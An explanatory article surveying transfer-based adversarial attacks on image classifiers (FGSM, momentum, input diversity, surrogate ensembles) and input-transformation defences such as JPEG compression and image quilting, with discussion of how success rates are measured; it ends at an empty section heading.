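# How well input-level defences stop adversarial attacks built on a copy of the model

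## What a transfer attack is and how its success is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly. The standard ways of making one require the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Many companies keep their weights secret and let customers use the model only through an online service. An attacker without the weights can instead use a transfer attack, which means crafting the input on another model that does the same job (the surrogate) and then submitting it to the model under attack (the target).

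Defenders can transform, clean or reject inputs before the target classifies them. They can also train the target on attacked inputs with their correct labels, which is called adversarial training. It is hard to judge from a published percentage how well these defences work, because the figure depends on the surrogate, the attack, the size of the allowed change and how the experimenters counted a success.

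### Crafting the input

Given an image x, an image classifier f returns a probability for each label and predicts the label with the highest probability. The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that is close to zero when the classifier assigns nearly all its probability to the correct label y, and large when it assigns little to y. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the image to raise it. To decide how to adjust the image, the attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL, which contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

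Without a limit, the attacker could swap in a different picture. Most experiments therefore fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 16.

The quickest attack spends the whole budget at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

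x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here x_adv is the attacked image, and sign() gives the sign of each gradient entry, +1 or −1. Every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear within the budget, no other change of that size could raise it more, and the increase would be ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step no larger than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, and it changed the label that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, gave to a photograph.

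In practice the loss curves, and a single long step can overshoot. The repeated form, I-FGSM, takes T short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Π{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) }

The subscript t counts the steps, α is the length of one step (often ε/T), and Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) credits this refinement to Kurakin and colleagues. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the same procedure, usually started from a random point inside the budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, uses a typical setting of ε = 16/255 with ten steps of 1.6/255. Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label,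 whereas a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

In a transfer attack the f in these formulas is the surrogate. The gradient of the target never enters the calculation.

### Early evidence that attacks carry over

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that images altered to mislead one network also misled others, including networks with a different architecture or with no training images in common. One digit classifier misread 2.1% of clean digits and 5.9% of digits altered to mislead a network trained on separate data. Enlarging the perturbation raised the error rate on the altered digits to 43%.

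*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, supplied another case in the same year, attacking classifiers that flag malicious PDF files. The budget was a number of added keywords, since removing content tends to break a PDF. The attack already took repeated gradient steps and pulled the result back within the budget. In one scenario the attacker had the classifier itself. In the other she had only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had trained on, and trained a surrogate on the labels the target gave them. She evaded detection only slightly less often in the second scenario. Querying the target helped her very little, because it labelled almost every file correctly and, according to a footnote, the true labels worked about as well.

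Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between a standard network and an adversarially trained one, using FGSM on handwritten digits at ε = 0.25. That is about 64/255, four times the usual budget for photographs. They argued that this was acceptable because the digits are nearly black and white and people can still read them. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples crafted on the standard one, and the standard network misclassified 40.9% of those crafted on the trained one. Examples crafted directly on the trained network fooled it less often, 17.9% of the time. An attack with full access should do at least as well as one without, so one-step FGSM was evidently not the strongest attack on that network.

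In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) extended the method to models hosted by commercial services. They trained surrogates using only the labels that a remote model returned for inputs they chose. A classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the examples they crafted, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The researchers had created these models under their own accounts, so they were not attacking the companies' own products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google's Prediction API expected users to bring their own training data, unlike its ready-made Cloud Vision service. The experiment did show that an attacker could mislead a model without its weights, architecture or training set.

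In early experiments, transfer rates varied widely between types of model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, crafted adversarial images of digits on one kind of model and tested them on others, using ε = 0.25 for FGSM attacks. Depending on the surrogate, decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the images, while a deep neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. Most of this early work used small images and small networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* as the first extensive study of transfer between large models.

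### What the attacker can reach

An attacker who has the target model's weights is in the strongest position, because they can compute every gradient exactly. An attack that uses these gradients is called a white-box attack. Getting the weights may take no effort if the owner has published them, but may require theft if not.

An attacker without the weights may still be able to query the target. A query-based attack submits an image, reads the output, adjusts the image and repeats. It either estimates the gradient from the changes in output or searches more or less at random. How much the attacker learns from each query depends on whether the service returns a probability for every label, only the top few, or just the predicted label. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers whose inner workings the attacker cannot inspect, lists rate limits, fees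 and the fear of arousing suspicion as constraints on such attackers. These constraints don't apply when the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave, which hides the weights but allows unlimited queries.

An attacker can use the same queries to build an extracted copy, a surrogate trained on the target's answers. Most of the work then comes at the start, because once the copy exists the attacker can craft any number of images on it without querying the target again. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries for each of the Amazon and Google models in their study of transfer between kinds of model. This approach requires the attacker to know how to train a model, and it gives the service's operator a chance to notice the queries.

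An attacker can train a surrogate on similar data without contacting the target. This requires a labelled dataset, computing power and some skill. Papernot and colleagues thought the dataset requirement alone would stop many attackers when the task calls for tens of thousands of labelled examples.

The easiest surrogate to obtain is a public one, a model for the same task that anyone can download. In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) base their threat model on an attacker who can use any public model and any known attack algorithm, but cannot train or fine-tune a network or query the target repeatedly. They easily assembled 24 suitable models from public collections for each of three image datasets. Keeping the target's weights secret, strictly limiting queries and monitoring for extraction do not stop an attacker from downloading such models.

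Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that combine these positions. The attacker can craft a first attempt on a surrogate and refine it with queries to the target, or use a few queries to tune the surrogate.

An attacker who uses a public surrogate, or one trained on similar data, can do all the trial and error without querying the target, so a transfer attack may need only one submission. Some attackers get only one try. A malware author may have no way to test against the victim's detector beforehand, and someone trying to fool an authentication system may be caught at the first failure. When attackers can retry, the usual success rates understate the danger because they count only one attempt per image. An attack that works 20% of the time would succeed at least once in three tries about 49% of the time if the tries were independent, although attempts crafted on similar surrogates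 tend to fail together.

### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of untouched inputs that the target labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share on attacked inputs, and it has no meaning apart from the attack and the budget. The attack success rate turns this round and counts the target's failures. Wang and colleagues compute it over the whole set of attacked images:

success rate = (number of attacked images with f(x_adv) ≠ y) / (number of attacked images)

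Here f is again the target. Under this rule, the success rate is 100% minus robust accuracy, and an image that the target would have misclassified without the attack counts as a success.

Suppose a target has a clean error of 30%. Someone attacks 100 images and the target fails on 35. The success rate is 35%, yet the attack added only 5 points. A second target with 5% clean error that also fails on 35 images has the same success rate, and there the attack added 30. Other scoring rules give different answers for the first target. Assume that its 30 original mistakes all stay mistakes, and that the attack moves 9 of them from one wrong label to another:

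| What counts as a success | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, over all images | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| A right answer turned wrong, over images first classified correctly | 5 of 70 | 7% |
| Any change in the target's answer, over all images | 5 + 9 of 100 | 14% |

All three rules appear in the literature. Suya and colleagues found that the evaluations they surveyed implicitly start from correctly labelled images, as in the second row. Papernot and colleagues' formal definition of transfer counts changes in the target's answer, as in the third row. The choice hardly matters for a digit classifier with 1% or 2% clean error, but it matters a good deal for adversarially trained models, which usually have lower clean accuracy.

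This effect has occurred in real experiments. One of the simple classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested misread 21.1% of the adversarial digits crafted on a deeper network, but it also misread 21.2% of the unaltered training digits, so the attack did not raise its error rate.

The success rates in a modern benchmark by Wang and colleagues probably include images that the model misclassifies without any attack. The surrogate is ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and the budget is 16/255. The adversarially trained target fails on 40.0% of images under FGSM, 39.7% under I-FGSM and 40.6% under a version of I-FGSM with momentum. The similarity of these rates suggests that most of the failures would occur without an attack. A floor of this size is plausible, because the best adversarially trained ImageNet model that Sitawarin and colleagues could find for comparison had a clean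 accuracy of 63.0%, so it misclassified 37% of unaltered images. MEF, the strongest gradient-based attack in the benchmark, raises the target's failure rate to 47.6%. If the floor is near 39%, MEF adds 8 or 9 points, and the headline number makes the defence look several times weaker than it is.

The choice of attack can also make a model look safer than it is. On the surrogate, ResNet-50, I-FGSM succeeds on 99.6% of images and FGSM on 49.2%. When the attacks are transferred to an undefended standard vision transformer, which has a quite different design, I-FGSM does worse than FGSM, succeeding on 7.5% of images compared with 11.9%. MEF, with the same surrogate and budget, succeeds on 68.4% of images against the same transformer.

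Sitawarin and colleagues guard against this by reporting robust accuracy for the most damaging pair of surrogate and attack, out of 24 public models and 11 algorithms. They assume that the attacker knows the defence and picks the pair accordingly. Averaging over all 264 pairs would give a higher robust accuracy, but it would describe an attacker who chooses at random. Comparisons between attacks can also mislead if they ignore running time. Researchers commonly give every attack the same number of steps, but an attacker cares about what works in the time available. Suya and colleagues found that some attacks reach higher success rates when every attack gets the same amount of time, which lets the faster ones run for more steps.

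## Why an attack built on a copy also fools the original

A transfer attack changes an image to raise the surrogate's loss, and it works only if the same change also raises the target's loss. That depends mainly on how closely the two models' gradients align. Attackers cannot measure this alignment without access to the target, but they can keep the perturbation from depending on the peculiarities of one surrogate. Most methods for improving transfer try to do this.

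### Gradient alignment

If the perturbation δ is small, the target's loss on the attacked image is approximately

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + δ · ∇ₓL(f(x), y)

where f is the target. The last term multiplies the change in each pixel by the target's gradient for that pixel and adds up the results. A pixel change helps the attacker if its sign matches the sign of the target's gradient there, and hurts if it doesn't.

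Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this approximation to work out how much of an attack's strength survives the transfer. Their main case limits the overall length of the perturbation, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes (the ℓ2 norm). Under that limit, the best perturbation for the surrogate points straight along the surrogate's gradient. Write g for the target's gradient, ĝ for the surrogate's and θ for the angle between them. The target's loss then rises by

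ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

A white-box attacker would raise the target's loss by about ε · ‖g‖, so cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that a transfer attack keeps. This share, called the gradient alignment of the two models, is 1 when their gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The other factor, ‖g‖, depends only on the target. If small input changes barely move the target's loss, any attack is harder. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

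Most image experiments limit the change to each pixel to at most ε, so the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. The rise in the target's loss becomes ε · Σ sign(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ, where g is the target's gradient. Getting a sign right or wrong therefore matters more where the target's gradient entry is larger.

A classifier with four inputs shows the effect. The target computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ and answers correctly when the score is positive. Before the attack, the score is 0.5, which is the target's margin. The attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.1. They lower every input whose weight looks positive and raise every input whose weight looks negative.

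| Model used to craft the attack | Its weights | Change to the inputs | Target's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target (white-box) | (2, −1, 1, −2) | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, wrong |
| The surrogate | (1, −2, −1, −1) | (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, still right |
| The surrogate with its third sign corrected | (1, −2, 1, −1) | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, wrong |

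The surrogate has the wrong sign on only the third weight. The third change therefore raises the target's score by 0.1, while the other three lower it by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, for a net fall of 0.4. This is less than the margin, but it would have been enough for an input with a margin of 0.3. If the wrong sign had instead been on the first weight, which is twice as large as the third in the target, the net fall would have been only 0.2.

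Under a per-pixel budget, only the signs of the weights matter, so an attack built on the corrected surrogate does as much damage as one built on the target, even though three of the surrogate's four weights have the wrong size and its cosine with the target is 0.84. For the uncorrected surrogate, the cosine is 0.60, but the share of the damage that survives the transfer is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The cosine therefore gives the surviving share exactly under an ℓ2 budget but is only a guide under a per-pixel one.

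The example also shows why attackers who rely on transfer usually use the largest perturbation allowed. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate has no margin to make up for the perturbation's weaker effect on the target. Demontis and colleagues therefore looked for the perturbation that made the surrogate misclassify the input with the most confidence, rather than the smallest one that caused an error.

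One test of the theory used small models that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. The target and surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits each, and the attacker made no queries. Target-surrogate pairs with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations. Alignment also correlated with the ratio of the target's error under the transfer attack to its error under the white-box attack. Results were similar on a second task, detecting Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app, up to a limit of 30.

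Regularisation is a penalty during training that favours smoother functions. Among models of the same type, heavily regularised targets had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better, and heavily regularised surrogates produced attacks that transferred better. The researchers linked the second finding to how much a surrogate's loss at a given point changes after retraining on a fresh sample of data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may exploit a feature specific to one training run. Cutting the training data to a fifth hardly weakened the attacks from the smoother surrogates.

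Gradients don't fully explain why these attacks transfer, since random forests, which have none, were also easy to fool on the digits. In one tree, a node separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The experiments also used two-class problems and small models, so the correlations don't show how well gradient alignment predicts transfer between large image networks. Hiding the target's weights prevents the attacker from measuring the gradient size and angle used in the formula, but it doesn't change either one.

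### Why separately trained models agree

Alignment doesn't explain why two networks with different designs and training images have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity to the data. They define a feature as any function h that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y · h(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can flip its sign.

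Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use non-robust features whenever they improve it. If these features are in the data, two networks trained on similar data will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that flips them for one network will also flip them for the other.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took an image of, say, a dog, chose another class, such as cat, and altered the image slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat" and trained a new network on images made this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly when the wrong class was chosen at random. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%.

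A stricter version always paired a class with the same wrong class, so that every dog was labelled a cat. A network that learned from what people can see in these images would therefore misclassify ordinary dogs. Accuracy on ordinary images was still 43.7%. That accuracy must have come from the perturbations, which carried real information about what cats look like to a network.

The researchers then linked this to transfer by training five architectures on the stricter dataset, whose perturbations were crafted on a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these perturbations, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled a standard model of that architecture. The sample is small, but the result fits the theory. It suggests that a defender gains little by retraining the target or switching to a new architecture, as long as the attacker can find a surrogate trained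 on similar data.

Critics have mostly questioned how many adversarial examples the theory explains. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features and from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but point out that he designed them not to transfer. His result therefore shows that the theory does not explain every adversarial example, but it is consistent with the theory's explanation of transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version of the experiment, a small part of the accuracy comes from robust features that leak into the perturbations. Leakage is a weaker objection to the stricter version, where robust features favour the wrong class.

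Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in their own right, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Even if either paper is right, models still overlap in ways that an attacker can exploit.

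### Why plain iterative attacks transfer poorly

I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate, yet it often transfers worse than the cruder one-step FGSM. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compare this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Here the adversarial example corresponds to the model and the surrogate to the training data. FGSM underfits because it assumes the loss is linear. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's loss so closely that it can end up in a small region of wrong answers that exists only in that network.

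The attacks used ε = 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that every network in the study classified correctly before the attack. Attacks crafted on Inception-v3, a Google image classifier, became steadily less successful against other networks as the number of steps rose from one to ten. However, the multi-step attack I-FGSM was more successful than the single-step FGSM in two of the twelve pairings of standard models, both with Inception-v3 as the target.

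### Momentum

Dong and colleagues changed the attack so that each step follows a running total of past gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, starts with g₀ = 0 and repeats two updates:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here f is the surrogate, g is now the running total, and μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Dividing by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, stops a single step with a large gradient from dominating. With μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM. Transfer was best at about μ = 1, where the attack adds up all the gradients so far.

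Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so MI-FGSM moves it up four times. Momentum keeps the pixel moving in the persistent direction despite temporary reversals, which are more likely to reflect local detail in the surrogate's loss. Dong and colleagues confirmed that successive steps point in more similar directions with momentum. They suggest that momentum also improves transfer in a simpler way, because steps that don't cancel leave a larger total perturbation within the same per-pixel budget.

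Momentum has since become a standard component of transfer attacks, and researchers keep proposing refinements. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports consistently higher success rates after adding an adaptive rule to several momentum attacks. This result comes from the paper's own comparison, and Wang and colleagues found that several earlier refinements did worse than older methods when tested under the same conditions.

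### Varying the input

People who train image classifiers often randomly crop or resize the training images to reduce overfitting. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, do the same to the image under attack. At each step, with probability p, they resize the current image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size below 330 by 330, then place it at a random position in a 330 by 330 frame and fill the rest with zeros. They calculate the gradient through this transformation and apply the resulting step to the untransformed image. The attack therefore tends to find perturbations that still work after small changes in position and scale.

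With p = 0 this is ordinary I-FGSM. With p = 1 the attack transfers much better but fools the surrogate itself less often, since the surrogate never processes the untransformed image while the attack is running. The researchers used p = 0.5 in their main experiments. Attacking 5,000 photographs that all the networks first classified correctly, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 15/255, they obtained these success rates:

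| Attack | On the surrogate | On Inception-v4 | On ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| I-FGSM with input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% |

All four iterative attacks fool the surrogate equally well, so success on the surrogate doesn't predict success on the target. Momentum and input diversity work better together than alone, and against Inception-v4 the combination succeeds more than four times as often as I-FGSM. These tests used a standard model as the surrogate, and *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input diversity stops helping when the surrogate is robust. Random resizing and padding was previously used as a defence, and here the attacker prepares for it.

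### Averaging gradients

Input diversity uses one random version of the image per step. An attacker with more computing time can average the gradients from several versions. The gradient components that differ between versions then tend to cancel, leaving those that all the versions share.

The translation-invariant method averages gradients over shifted copies of the image. It approximates this average by blurring a single gradient with a bell-shaped filter, which avoids computing a gradient for every shift. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) averages over resolutions instead. Its method blurs the image and makes three smaller copies, keeping every second row, every second column, or both. It repeats this on the copy reduced in both directions, resizes all six copies to the original dimensions, and averages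 their gradients with that of the full image.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255, the multi-scale attack succeeded an average of 32.8% of the time against seven defended models, while input diversity succeeded 13.0% of the time. Both attacks included momentum and took ten steps. However, the multi-scale attack calculates seven gradients per step, compared with one for input diversity, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

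Other methods average over neighbouring images, which differ from the current one by small random changes to the pixels. VMI-FGSM, as Wang and colleagues describe it, first calculates a correction:

V(x) = average of ∇ₓL(f(x′), y) over neighbours x′ − ∇ₓL(f(x), y)

The attack adds V(x) to the gradient at x before updating the momentum. V(x) is the average gradient around x minus the gradient at x. In this form the gradient at x cancels, and the attack follows the average slope around x. Jaggedness in the surrogate's loss at exactly x therefore has little influence on the step.

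### Looking for flat maxima

Averaging affects the path an attack takes, and some newer attacks are also designed to control where that path ends. If the surrogate's loss has a tall, narrow spike at one point and a broad, slightly lower plateau at another, an attack that maximises the loss will end on the spike. If the target's loss has a similar shape but is shifted slightly, an image on the spike loses almost all its effect, while an image on the plateau still works.

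The reverse adversarial perturbation method, RAP, builds this possibility into the objective:

maximise over x_adv: the minimum over small n of L(f(x_adv + n), y)

For each candidate image, the attack runs an inner search for the small change that does most to restore the right answer. It then favours candidates whose loss stays high even after that change. Other methods look for regions where the loss is flat by penalising steep gradients around the final image.

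Gubri (2023), in *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, explains the benefit of flatness with the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis. He applies the idea to the surrogate's weights as well as to the image. One of his methods, LGV, trains an existing surrogate for a few more rounds with a high learning rate, which makes each training step move the weights further. It saves several versions of the weights during this training and uses them to craft the attack. In his experiments, LGV beat four established techniques and their combinations by 1.8 to 59.9 percentage points.

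Gubri also rejects earlier researchers' view that non-robust features explain why attacks often transfer better from surrogates whose training stopped early. He observed that transfer peaks when the learning rate drops during training, which is also when the surrogate's loss becomes markedly less sharp. When he trained surrogates to minimise sharpness directly, attack success rates were up to 47 points higher than with early stopping. Because he changed the sharpness deliberately, this result is better evidence than the timing alone. It suggests that shared features do not fully explain which surrogate works best.

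### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker with several surrogates can look for one perturbation that fools them all. Averaging the surrogates can remove errors that the attacker could not detect from any one of them. In the four-input example, suppose the attacker also has a second surrogate with weights (2, 1, 2, −1). Its second sign is wrong, and an attack built on it alone fails like the first, lowering the target's score by only 0.4. Adding its weights to those of the first surrogate, (1, −2, −1, −1), gives (3, −1, 1, −2). All four signs now match the target's, and the attack lowers the score by the full 0.6.

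An attacker who combines several neural networks can average their losses, their predicted probabilities (the choice of Liu and colleagues) or their logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Dong and colleagues compared the three options by crafting attacks on three standard networks and testing them on a fourth. With MI-FGSM at ε = 16/255 and Inception-v3 as the target, averaging logits succeeded on 87.9% of images, probabilities on 83.3% and losses on 81.9%. Attacks built on the best single surrogate succeeded on 69.8%. Averaging logits also worked best against the other three targets. An ensemble attack of this kind won both attack contests at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017.

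The errors cancel only if the surrogates make different ones. If the second surrogate in the example had also had the wrong sign on its third weight, adding the two would not have helped. Networks of similar design may share such errors. This could explain why, in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, four convolutional surrogates together fooled a vision transformer on only 32.2% of images, up from 14.5% with one.

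## Compressing, resizing and checking the input

A service can alter every image before passing it to its classifier. If t is the alteration and f the classifier, the service computes f(t(x)) for an image x instead of f(x). The defender hopes that t destroys the attacker's perturbation but leaves enough of the picture for f to recognise. Such an input transformation requires no knowledge of the attack, and many systems already resize and compress their inputs. The next section covers defences that add random noise or clean the image with a learned model.

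### What each transformation removes

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs: JPEG compression, reduced bit depth, cropping, total-variation minimisation and image quilting.

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine checkerboards. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step size. If a perturbation raises the strength of one pattern from 3 to 8, a step of 20 rounds both values to 0 and the change disappears. With a step of 4, the values become 4 and 8, so most of the change survives. JPEG uses larger steps for finer patterns, so it removes fine-grained perturbations better than smooth ones, but it also removes some of the image's own fine texture. Guo,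 Rana and colleagues used a quality setting of 75 out of 100.

Reducing the bit depth allows fewer values per pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this discards part of the picture along with the perturbation. At 3 bits, the setting in the 2017 experiments, only eight values remain, about 36 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. Rounding removes a change of 16 if the pixel still rounds to the same value, but if the change pushes the pixel across a rounding threshold, it grows to about 36. If pixel values are spread evenly, 44% of pixels cross a threshold, and the average change after rounding is still 16. Rounding mainly helps in areas of flat colour whose values are far from a threshold.

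Cropping and resizing remove little of the perturbation, but they move and rescale it so that it no longer lines up with the network's filters as the attacker planned. Guo, Rana and colleagues took 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224 by 224 image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the predictions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, used random resizing and padding, which they later used in their input-diversity attack. The defence's settings allow 12,528 versions of each image.

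Total-variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the image from them. The total variation TV(z) of an image z adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the defence solves

minimise over z: ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here M is 1 for the pixels kept and 0 for the others, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and λ (0.03 in the experiments) sets how strongly the method favours smooth images. Suppose an attack changes four neighbouring pixels in a row from 100 each to 116, 84, 116 and 84. The sum of the differences between neighbours rises from 0 to 96, and the method pulls the values back together. If the attack instead raises all four to 116, the differences stay at 0 and the method does little to undo the change. The method also smooths real texture. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the method slows the service,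 because it has to solve an optimisation problem for every input.

Image quilting replaces the whole image with patches of 5 by 5 pixels from a database of a million clean patches, choosing for each position one that resembles the original. None of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier, but they still influence which patches the method picks. Quilted images look rough, and a network trained only on ordinary photographs classifies them much less accurately.

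Training the network on transformed images recovers some of the lost accuracy. The ResNet-50 in these experiments classified about 76% of clean photographs correctly without any defence. With this training, it classified 69.7% correctly with quilting, 66.3% with total-variation minimisation and 65.4% with cropping. Random resizing and padding reduces accuracy far less, even without retraining. Xie and colleagues tested it on 5,000 photographs that all their networks had classified correctly, and the networks still classified between 97.3% and 99.3% of them correctly.

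### The claims made in 2017

Guo, Rana and colleagues claimed that their best defences eliminated 60% of strong "grey-box" attacks and 90% of strong "black-box" ones. They measured a perturbation's size by dividing its ℓ2 norm by that of the image, and most of their tables use an average ratio of 0.06. On an image of medium brightness, this means changing every pixel by about 8/255, half the usual budget. The attacks were FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, and Carlini–Wagner also penalises large changes.

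In the grey-box tests, the attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know about the transformation. The classifier labelled 40–60% of attacked images correctly with averaging over crops, and 30–40% with total-variation minimisation and quilting. Without a defence, the attacks nearly always succeeded.

The black-box tests transferred attacks from a surrogate, an ordinary ResNet-50, to another network trained on transformed images. With quilting, a ResNet-50 target had 65.6% accuracy under I-FGSM and 64.1% under Carlini–Wagner, compared with 70.1% on clean images. An Inception-v4 target that combined cropping, total-variation minimisation and quilting kept its accuracy above 70% under all four attacks.

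These strong figures depend heavily on the surrogate. In a further experiment, the attacker had the weights of the network trained on quilted images but still didn't know about the quilting step. Accuracy fell to 33.2% under I-FGSM and 30.5% under Carlini–Wagner, at the same perturbation size. The defence quilted the attacked images in both experiments, so about half of its accuracy in the transfer test came from the mismatch between a surrogate trained on ordinary photographs and a target trained on quilted ones. An attacker who guesses the transformation can reduce that mismatch by training a surrogate on quilted images. Guo, Rana and colleagues left attacks designed around their defences to future work.

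They also reported that the three transformations had between 34.5% and 44.9% accuracy under DeepFool, 18 to 24 times the 1.84% accuracy of a publicly released adversarially trained network. The researchers acknowledged that this comparison favoured their method, because the attacker did not know about part of the defence.

Xie and colleagues also began with an attacker who had the network's weights but did not know about the defence. They then tested one who knew about the resizing and padding and looked for a perturbation that worked on 21 different versions of the image at once. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3. They ran the last test on only 500 of the 5,000 images because it required much more computation.

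| Attack | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware | Defence, attacker uses 21 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

The near-perfect scores in the third column are due more to how the attacks work than to the strength of the defence. DeepFool stops as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push it back. In a separate test, enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels on each side raised accuracy under Carlini–Wagner from 2.6% to 97.8%. FGSM uses the full perturbation allowed, as a transfer attacker normally would, and resizing and padding blocked far fewer of its attacks. The benefit against FGSM disappeared once the attacker prepared for the transformation.

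Xie and colleagues entered the NIPS 2017 defence contest with their method added to a network adversarially trained with attacks from several models. The contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), records that the entry came second. Against 156 attacks, it scored 0.924, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773. The entry averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each image, so this gain does not come from a single random resize.

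### Rejecting inputs that get inconsistent answers

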